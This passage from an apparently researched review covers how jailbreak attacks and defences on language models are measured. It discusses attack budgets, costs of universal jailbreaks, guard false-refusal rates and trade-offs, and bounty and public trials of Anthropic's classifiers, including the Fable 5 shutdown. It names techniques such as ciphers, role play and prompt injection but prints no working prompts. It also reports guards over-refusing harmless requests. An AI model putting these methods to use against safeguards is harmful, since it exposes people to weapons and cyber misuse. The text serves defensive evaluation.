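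Some attacks cannot use a large budget. One set of eight hand-written templates runs out after eight calls, but within those calls it succeeded on 95.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, about as many as Best-of-N reached in 100 calls. For these reasons, He and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate at every budget up to the limit.

### Calls or computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, prefer to measure an attacker's effort by the computation used. They borrow the work factor from cryptography, where engineers rate a cipher by how much computing an attacker needs to break it. They add up the arithmetic operations that the target model, any attacking model and the judge perform during an attack, and plot the success rate against the total.

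Attacks that look equal by other measures can differ in how much computation they need. On an open model with no safety training, GCG, hand-written templates and PAIR all reached 100% success within ten steps. But GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as the templates to reach 50%, because each of its steps tries 128 candidate suffixes.

The measure also mixes a model's resistance with the computation needed to run it. Between the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models, the computation GCG needed for a 50% success rate rose 20-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models resist GCG better, but the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step takes about 15 times as much computation. Most of the increase would have appeared even if GCG had needed the same number of steps on both models. The success rate within ten steps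 did fall, from 99% to 73%, so the larger model was somewhat harder to break.

He and colleagues give three reasons for counting calls to the target instead of computation. Every black-box attack has to call the target, whereas only some use a second model or gradients. Companies also restrict calls, through rate limits and suspended accounts. And a tester can count calls exactly, but can only guess at the computation inside a closed model. Computation is easy to miscount even with open models. The formula in *Risk Under Pressure* implies that one call to its judge takes about 29 trillion operations, yet the paper lists some whole attacks at eight trillion, so those totals apparently leave out some of the judge's computation.

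Counting calls to the target leaves out work done elsewhere. The attack with the best average in *Fair ASR* succeeded on 98.7% of requests with only 3.9 target calls each, but it may have a second model rewrite the prompt up to ten times before sending anything to the target. The paper therefore reports calls to the attacking model separately. It acknowledges that counting target calls also leaves out message length, prices and the labour of writing templates.

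Counting an attack's computation doesn't include the work done to prepare it either. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which favours this measure, notes that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as using no computation.

Whether to measure an attack's budget in calls or computation depends on which one limits the attacker in the threat model. For a company's closed service, that is usually calls. Nobody limits calls to a model with public weights, so computation is the better measure there.

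### CASCADE: fairness rules and combined defences

Luo and Han extended the idea of equal terms to defences. Their framework, CASCADE, covers 19 attacks and 15 defences under five rules:

1. Every attacker can write the user's prompt and nothing else.
2. Attacks of the same type get the same number of calls per request.
3. Defences compete first on how well the protected model answers ordinary questions, and only the best-ranked go forward.
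4. Each attack keeps its original budget when it faces a defence.
5. The final choice weighs security against answer quality and running costs.

The budgets are equal only within a type of attack. Templates that dictate the style of the answer get five calls, while attacks written by another model get 80, so comparing those two types would be unfair. Luo and Han also ran plain requests at each budget, which is a useful control. With five calls, plain requests succeeded on 7% of goals on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. Three well-known prompts that assign the model a persona did worse than this, scoring 0 or 1%.

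No single defence was best at everything, but combinations did well. These are the three that Luo and Han recommend. They measured the cut in attack success on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the change in answer quality on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, and the delay on the Llama model alone:

| Combination | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
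|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Two input guards, with less memory | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

Luo and Han then tried the combinations on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a mostly new set of harmful requests. Attack success still fell by 85 to 100%. But with the two larger combinations, the models refused 7 to 8% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, compared with 1.2% with the smallest and none without a defence. Luo and Han call the loss of usefulness minimal, which may be true for everyday questions but not for a service whose users often ask borderline ones.

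The second test, on the newer models, used the same five attacks that had been used to choose the combinations. It therefore covers new models and requests, but not new attacks.

### An equal budget does not make an attack adaptive

Luo and Han picked those five attacks because they succeeded against undefended models, and they acknowledge that this could miss attacks suited to a particular defence. They were wary of choosing attacks to suit each defence because readers might suspect cherry-picking. Giving each attack the same number of calls does not make up for missing the well-suited ones, since an attacker can waste every call on something the defence was built to stop.

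*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) gave an attacker a library of 30 published attacks and five attempts per request. When the attacker tried them in order of past success, it succeeded on 77% of requests to GPT-5.2. With the guard model Llama Guard in front, the same procedure succeeded on 19%. The guard also changed the ranking of attacks, and the one previously ranked first was no longer among the ten most effective.

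The attacker then reordered the list using a language model's suggestions and the results of earlier requests. This raised the success rate against the guard to 34.6%, with the same attacks and the same budget of five attempts. A tester who kept the old order would have missed almost half of these successes. An attacker who could redesign the attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did, might have found more.

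An attack that suits the defence can succeed more often than another attack with a much larger budget. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a guard model cut the success rate of one automated search from 74% to 3%. A different attack, in which a model rewrote its own prompts, got past the same guard on 19% of requests with a thirtieth of the search budget. A report that gives an attacker's budget should therefore also describe how the attacker used it, including any time spent studying the defence.

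### The price of a universal jailbreak

Money is the easiest unit for a non-specialist to interpret. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) estimated what an attacker would pay for a jailbreak that works across a whole domain. They assembled attacks from 67 components, such as ways of framing a request, encodings and follow-up messages. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester composed another 500.

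They counted a jailbreak as universal if it obtained harmful answers to at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five domains, four on weapons and one on cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each variant on eight requests per domain. They tried variants that succeeded on at least half of these on 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half on the full set.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random variants | In 500 expert variants | Average cost of each random find |
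|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the amount spent divided by the number of finds. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop there, so Timm and colleagues also made a second estimate:

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried before one works × correction for near-duplicates.

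The correction matters because ten finds may be small variations on one idea, which would give an attacker fewer than ten separate chances of success. By this method, a universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini. Those ranges exclude biology, where the random search found nothing on either model. If the attacker skips the quick screening and tests every variant on about 100 requests, the ranges rise to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. Grok was cheaper to break under every version of the calculation, but the dollar figures depend heavily on how the attacker works, and they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

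The random search probably overstates the effort an experienced attacker would need. On Grok, 77% of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tuned the variants to either model.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that query the live target repeatedly and adapt to its responses, because running such a search for every variant would have cost too much. The leaderboard is therefore a static test, though a large one. They say such searches can be most useful against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that these systems resist combinations of known techniques, but much weaker evidence that they resist an attacker who adapts.

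### What zero finds in 1,000 draws allows

Finding nothing in a random sample puts a limit on how common universal jailbreaks can be in the pool. By the formula used earlier for held-out families, a tester who finds none in 1,000 independent draws can say with 95% confidence that the share of working variants is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.3%.

In a pool of 100 million, that still allows up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks, provided that every variant had the same chance of selection.

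The sampling did not quite meet that condition, because Timm and colleagues drew about 43 variants from each of 23 core strategies, and some strategies may allow many more combinations than others. The result for any one strategy is also much weaker than the result for the pool. Even with no successes in 43 draws, up to about 7% of a strategy's variants could work.

The judge's errors make the limit looser still. In 600 answers that people checked, the automated judge missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. If those rates hold throughout, a variant that truly worked on 75% of requests would score about

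0.764 × 75% + 0.023 × 25% ≈ 58%,

and the test would reject it. A variant would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The checkers could measure the misses only on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, because the answers they sampled from Claude and GPT models contained no real successes. For every model, though, the zero is a count of variants that passed a stricter bar than the stated one.

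Timm and colleagues similarly estimate a cost from the searches that found nothing, and conclude that finding a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. This is the average cost of a random search if working variants are as common as is consistent with the data. A lucky attacker would pay less, and a skilled one might too. They report the same $14,200 for every model and domain where they found no jailbreak, even though the models' prices differ, so the figure works better as a general threshold than as the price of breaking a particular system.

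The 500 expert variants are not a random sample, so they can't be used to calculate such a percentage. They may still be the stronger evidence, because expert variants succeeded 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and about 26 times as often on Gemini. If Claude or GPT had a similar weakness, the expert would have been much more likely to find it than random variants would.

### Matching false refusals

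When Timm and colleagues sent Claude Fable 5 the plain harmful requests, its filters blocked every one before the model produced any text. A system that blocked every message about chemistry would also get a perfect score on the harmful chemistry requests. The leaderboard gives no figures for harmless requests, so readers cannot tell how often the filters block a student's chemistry question.

Most guards give each message a score and block those above a threshold, so a developer can stop more attacks by accepting more false refusals. Suppose that two guards perform as follows at three settings. The figures are invented:

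| False refusals | Attacks that guard A stops | Attacks that guard B stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 45% |
| 1% | 80% | 70% |
| 5% | 95% | 90% |

If A's developers publish their result at 1% and B's developers publish theirs at 5%, B appears better, with 90% to A's 80%. But A is better when both are compared at 1%, or both at 5%. At 0.1%, which a very large service might require, B is better. Neither guard is better at every rate, and the two published figures are not enough to tell which is better at any given rate.

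Published comparisons are often unfair because the defences have different false-positive rates. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) compares a new defence that wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts with rivals that flagged between 0.1% and 2.2%. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts and JBShield rejected one, though the paper acknowledges that Llama Guard's stronger blocking came with more false refusals.

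McKenzie and colleagues avoided the problem by adjusting their guards to the same false refusal rate before comparing them. If a defence has no threshold to adjust, a tester can plot how many attacks it stops against how many harmless requests it refuses, as *TERM* does. If one defence is better on both measures, as *TERM* reports for its own method on three models, it ranks higher however a reader weighs the two.

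Defences matched on one set of harmless prompts may not be matched on another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* set several defences to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, and found that they blocked different shares of other harmless prompts. A system made of several defences also needs to be tested as a whole. From separate measurements of each defence, the study predicted that a stack of seven would refuse 60% of borderline harmless prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%.

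### Scoring the quality of answers

A model can comply with a request and still give the attacker nothing useful. Suppose two attacks each get a model to comply with 60 of 100 harmful requests. With the first attack, 50 of the answers are complete and on topic. With the second, only 10 are, and the rest are vague or answer a different question. A test that scores only compliance would rate the attacks as equal, although the first produces five times as many useful answers.

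Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack can also make a good defence look useless. *Snare* (2026) tested a defence against an automated attack that stops as soon as an answer contains no refusal. On two of three models, every non-refusing answer was harmless, and on the third 96% were.

He and colleagues add a quality score to ASR@B. A language model rates an answer to each request from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it is, with refusals scoring zero. On GPT-5, with up to 20 calls, one attack had a success rate of 33% and an average quality of 0.21, while another succeeded slightly less often, at 31%, but had a higher average quality of 0.29. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that when attacks failed, it was usually because the disguise had brought in irrelevant material that made the answer unhelpful.

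A specific and convincing answer can be wrong. Timm and colleagues scored answers for compliance, relevance and the presence of expected details, but did not check whether the details were correct. They cite recent research showing that the loss of ability caused by jailbreaks disappears as models become more capable. If that holds, developers cannot rely on errors in the answers to prevent harm.

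### A protocol for someone who has built a defence

Most of the steps below come from the named studies. Those marked "inferred" are based on the evidence but do not appear in this form in any of the studies.

1. Write down what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend, and hold every attack to it. Luo and Han do this by allowing all attackers only the user's prompt.
2. Fix the largest budget, the number of rounds and the stopping point before seeing any results (inferred).
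3. Set aside at least one family of attacks, some harmful requests and some harmless ones until the defence is finished. Kang and colleagues kept attacks out of training in this way.
4. Run the undefended model and the best existing defence for the same threat. Include plain requests with the same number of calls, as Luo and Han did. Spend as much time tuning the existing defence as the new one (inferred).
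5. Adjust all the defences to the same false refusal rate, as McKenzie and colleagues did, then measure the complete system on a second collection of harmless prompts.
6. Freeze the defence and let the attackers move last, with its code and a full description. Nasr and colleagues recommend assuming an attacker who knows the design. The attackers should be people who did not build the defence, and they should also adapt their attacks to the rival defences, with the same budget for each (inferred).
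7. Run old, fixed attacks as well as adapted ones, since the bomb-making guard that Wang and colleagues built withstood new attacks and failed on an old one. Publish the success rate at every number of calls, and list computation, calls to other models and hours of work separately. Give the attacker the same amount of search with and without the defence (inferred). In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacks on defended models started from prompts already optimised on the undefended one, so they had more search behind them.
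8. Have someone check a sample of successes and failures without knowing which defence produced them, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* did. Report every answer the judge declined to score. In that study the judge declined 240 times, mostly on successful attacks, and counting these as failures would have lowered success rates by seven to nine percentage points. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reduces the problem by using a judge model without safety training.
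9. Release the defence, its settings and the code for the adapted attacks, so that other people can continue where the first attackers stopped (inferred). A developer who cannot release the weights can offer access to the running system, perhaps with a bounty.

### A protocol for someone who has invented an attack

1. State the claim together with the threat model. An author may want to show that the attack defeats a named system, that it exposes a gap in safety training, or that it is hard to stop, and each claim needs a different baseline (inferred).
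2. Fix the attack's rules and its budget, and prepare variants that an attacker could easily make. Peng and colleagues tested their defences on such variants as well as on the original attacks.
3. Run plain requests and simple repeated sampling with the same number of calls. In the tests by He and colleagues, repeated sampling had a higher average success rate than six of the seven attacks driven by another model.
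4. Test the attack on an undefended model and on a system that already stops other attacks, and give that system's false refusal rate. McKenzie and colleagues did this for STACK.
5. Give working examples to a separate team whose task is to stop the attack. Agree in advance on their hours and on how many false refusals they may cause, and let them move last (inferred). If no team is available, use the automatic method from *Rapid Response*.
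6. Test the new defence on variants that its builders have not seen. Then let the attacker adapt once more, and publish the success rate after each move, since the invented game gave anything from 5% to 70% depending on who had moved last (inferred).
7. Publish the success rate at every budget, with calls to the target and to other models listed separately, as He and colleagues do. Add the hours that people spent writing templates (inferred).
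8. Check the reported successes by hand against the original request, as Nasr and colleagues did, and score how complete the answers are. Where accuracy matters to the claim, ask someone who knows the subject (inferred).
9. Send the full results to the affected companies before publication, and let vetted researchers request them. Timm and colleagues did both. Include the best defence that the separate team built, and limit any claim that the attack is hard to stop to the approaches they tried and the hours they spent (inferred).

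## Open trials in which outsiders look for the attack

A tester can also let other people choose the attack. In an open trial, the tester names a forbidden outcome, such as detailed answers to a list of questions about weapons, and offers a reward to anyone who obtains it by any method. Because participants can invent new attacks during the trial, this is the most direct way to test a defence against an attack that nobody knows yet. The result still depends on who takes part, how long they try and what counts as winning. The human competition run by Nasr and colleagues was an open trial.

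Anthropic has run several open trials of Constitutional Classifiers, a line of jailbreak defences, and its published accounts of these trials show how much the conditions matter.

### Guards trained from written rules

The first Constitutional Classifiers were Anthropic's older pair of guards, which checked prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained them. The team first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model with no safety training then wrote questions and answers for each category. Other models translated them, reworded them or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the team trained the guards on the results together with ordinary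 harmless requests. To cover a new danger, developers can change the rules and generate new data without waiting to collect real attacks.

In an automated test on ten questions about chemical weapons, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the guards in place. These jailbreaks used methods that Sharma and colleagues had kept out of the training data. But the team chose the guards' thresholds by how many jailbreaks from its collection the guards caught. If that collection included the held-back jailbreaks, as the description suggests, they helped tune the defence. The test also used a fixed set of jailbreaks.

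On 5,000 real conversations, the guards raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

### The first bounty

The first trial with outsiders used an earlier prototype. Anthropic ran it through HackerOne as a bug bounty, which pays people to report security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. They had to find one jailbreak that would make Claude answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

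Payments rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000. Participants knew how the system was structured. For most of the programme, they could revise each submission once, after learning which of its answers had passed. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail expected from a model without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. If an answer had to include all the detail in the unguarded model's answer, no report passed on more than five.

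But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. The trial showed that guards could be very hard to beat when their refusal rate was higher than any company would accept. The version that refused only slightly more than Claude alone had not been through the trial.

Anthropic traced one report of apparently complete success to a software bug. The system had kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the guard flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the guards, which is fair if the question is how well the guards work. But an attacker would still have received the answers, and a test of the guards alone would not have revealed the bug.

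Participants also found weaknesses in the scoring. In some of the best reports, they reworded a question until its dangerous subject disappeared, or got very long answers that happened to contain many of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the scoring was easier to beat than the guards.

They then replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts on several versions of the system. A model with no safety training and no guards gave passing answers to only about 16% of them, so most of the prompts would have failed without any defences. Claude's training lowered the rate to 14%, and adding both guards lowered it to 0.5%. Without the replay, a reader might have credited the guards with stopping every prompt that failed.

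### The public demonstration

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 13,960 people tried and 339 got past the first question. Those 339 spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total on the challenge.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, partly because the jailbreak had to include parts of the final answer. The successful methods included ciphers, role play, harmless code words and prompt injection, all already well known.

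Two conditions made the attackers' task easier than it would be in real life. An automatic grader told them whether each answer had enough detail, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged all week, although in normal use its staff could have responded to the attacks they saw. On the other hand, a real attacker can keep going after seven days.

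Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) later stated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Going from seven questions to eight took at least three hours, so even a nearly universal jailbreak needed more work for each new question.

The same document argues that jailbreaks make answers worse, and states that the unguarded model consistently scored much higher. Its figures show one exception, a question on which passing jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points and the unguarded model 4.4. Over all eight questions, the jailbreaks scored about 69% as many points as the unguarded model. Participants usually moved on once an answer passed, so these scores do not show how good the answers could have become.

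### Using a broken trial to support a release

Anthropic wrote the safeguards report to show that it had met its AI Safety Level 3 standard. It had committed to this standard for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. The standard's seven requirements include trials with skilled attackers, monitoring and fast repair.

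Anthropic cited a trial that ended in a universal jailbreak as evidence for releasing a model. It accepted that the guards could be broken, but argued that this takes a skilled person many hours and that staff would usually notice a published jailbreak and fix the problem quickly. It expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

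That is more believable than a claim of invulnerability, but it depends on how soon Anthropic hears about a jailbreak and how well the repair works, as well as on the trial. To test repairs, the company split its earlier attack data by date and trained a guard on variations of the attacks in the first half. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took less than an hour, though putting a new guard into service could take days. On one set of difficult biology questions, false refusals rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

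The trials had also tested different guards from the ones Anthropic was about to use. The new guards were smaller and had to refuse fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be less robust. To compare the two systems, it replayed attacks from the bounty that had produced detailed answers. The old system blocked 93.1% of them and the new one 98.3%. This favours the new system, because participants had developed those attacks against an early version of the old one.

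Anthropic kept a bounty open for new jailbreaks, with rewards from $1,500 to $26,000. The top reward equals $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find. The company also watches black markets, because someone who can sell a jailbreak for more than the bounty has a reason not to report it.

### The next-generation guards

By January 2026, Anthropic had a system that needed less computation. A small probe reads the model's internal activations during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger guard, which reads the prompt and answer together. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

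It also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused 0.073% of requests on live traffic, and the drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, an attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions, but no attack that succeeded on all eight.

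This was the lowest rate of serious weaknesses for any version, but it is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. At the older system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%.

| | First bounty | Public demonstration | Final next-generation system |
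|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours | 1,736 hours |
| Largest reward | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Help for attackers | One retry after learning which answers passed | Automatic grader | Practice questions with marking schemes |
| Passed on every question | Nobody | Four participants, one with a universal jailbreak | Nobody |

A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. No participant in the bounty for an intermediate version got full answers to all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

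### What "nobody broke it in 3,000 hours" supports

Anthropic summed up its first bounty by saying that no participant had found a universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours. A reader might conclude that an attacker would need at least as long. That conclusion requires several further premises:

1. An hour of the participants' time is worth as much as an hour of the attacker's.
2. The participants were as skilled and well equipped as the attacker.
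3. The rewards gave them enough reason to keep trying and to report what they found.
4. They had as much access, feedback and knowledge of the defence as the attacker.
5. Every result harmful enough to matter would have counted as a success.
6. The system they attacked is the one in service.

The first premise fails most clearly. The best estimate is that the 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours in total, an average of 26 hours each. In the later demonstration, the fastest person to pass every question needed 33 hours. The two systems were different, but the comparison shows how a trial can total thousands of hours even though most participants stop too early. A hundred people who each spend 30 hours on a defence mostly learn the same first lessons, which one person working for 3,000 hours could build on.

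Even if we make the favourable assumption that every hour is equally likely to produce a jailbreak, finding none in 3,000 hours is still consistent with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. The reasoning is the same as for repeated attempts. The trial therefore could not rule out that a team of ten working full-time would typically break the defence in a few weeks.

Skill and equipment also matter, as the experts who broke the intermediate version showed. Participants in the first bounty ranged from professors and professional testers to motivated newcomers, so many of the total hours came from people who were unlikely to succeed.

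Higher pay attracts more skilled participants, but the payment rules also affect what they do. The first bounty paid in full for answers with half as much detail as the unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to improve an answer that had passed. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people with stronger incentives might have found more powerful attacks.

Participants in the trials got more feedback than real attackers would, but their access was limited. In the demonstration, they needed at least 40 rounds with the grader to pass the sixth question, and no real attacker would have that help. Participants in the first bounty knew the system's general design, but they had to work through the guarded model and had no copy of the guards to practise on. An attacker with a stolen copy of the guards could search for weaknesses without sending Anthropic any queries.

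The definition of success alone can change a trial's headline result. Anthropic's first bounty required answers to all ten questions. Cunningham and colleagues require only a majority, so the nine reports that passed on more than six questions may all have been universal jailbreaks by their definition. Sharma and colleagues would reply that many of those answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Experts would have to read the answers to settle this, and the rules of Anthropic's current bounty make that hard for outsiders. Anthropic says participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to reveal jailbreaks, the test questions or details of the guards.

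The last premise was false in the first bounty, because Anthropic never put the prototype into general service.

Even without these premises, the universal jailbreak from the public demonstration proves that somebody could break that system within a week, however skilled the other 338 participants were.

### Government testers

Government institutes can test a model before its release, and their staff don't depend on prizes and can bring specialist knowledge that few bounty hunters have. Under the UK AI Security Institute's published principles for evaluating safeguards, a developer should start by stating what the safeguards must achieve and later justify why the evidence is sufficient. The Level 3 report is structured in much the same way.

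In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has strong cybersecurity skills. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's leaderboard also listed none for Fable 5 the following month.

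Because the testers included specialists, this is better evidence about skilled attackers than an open bounty can provide. But Anthropic's statement gives only the total time for all teams combined, so a reader cannot tell how long the most capable team worked. The result was also made public by Anthropic, whose product the institutes were testing.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

No tester had found a universal jailbreak, but a dispute still arose over a smaller one. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

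The US government learned of the Amazon report and acted on Friday 12 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

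Shortly after 5 p.m., a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls. The order barred Anthropic from giving access to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic and officials disagreed mainly about how serious the jailbreak was. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials it was a narrow bypass and not a full jailbreak of the safeguards. Anthropic also argued that people could easily get the same results from other models. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to a later Fortune report.

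On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Fortune put at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to.

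To support its view, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This is strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself, which might have produced more on other software or if more determined attackers had used it. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

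Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new guard that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure does not show how well the guard would stop variants. The new guard also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

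The trials before launch had looked mainly for universal jailbreaks. They provided no agreed way to judge an attack that unlocked a few tasks, so the company and the government had to argue about how to judge one after the model was in use. Both could accept that Amazon's technique worked and still disagree about whether it justified a shutdown.

### A draft scale for severity

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that involve cyberattacks, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

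- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth** measures how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level. A reviewer can raise that level, for example if the problem has no quick fix, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however broad or easy to find it is.

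Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same output would score zero today, since every security scanner detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would also score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. An official who believed that the bypass unlocked dangerous new abilities would score it higher. Both sides in the June argument could have used the scale to see what they needed to measure, though it would not have ended the argument. They could have agreed on a list of comparison models and tasks, run the technique on fresh software and checked whether Fable 5 found anything that the others missed.

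The scale has weaknesses. Because the scores are added together, a jailbreak that gives modest help but is easy to find can be rated as severe as a more powerful one that is hard to find. The scale also compares jailbreaks with existing tools, so a jailbreak's rating falls whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards. That makes sense for judging how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, but it does not measure how dangerous the output is. Developers who score jailbreaks of their own models also have a reason to keep the scores low.

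Severity levels would still make trial results more informative. Organisers could set rewards by level and publish how many jailbreaks participants found at each level, along with the hours spent. A result such as "six jailbreaks at CJS-1 and none at CJS-3 or CJS-4" would have prepared the government for something like Amazon's report much better than the absence of a universal jailbreak did. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which could supply the first such counts.

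The levels could also help a company decide when to release a model. In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. An open trial could help show when the filters have improved enough, provided the company decides beforehand how severe a jailbreak must be to block a release.
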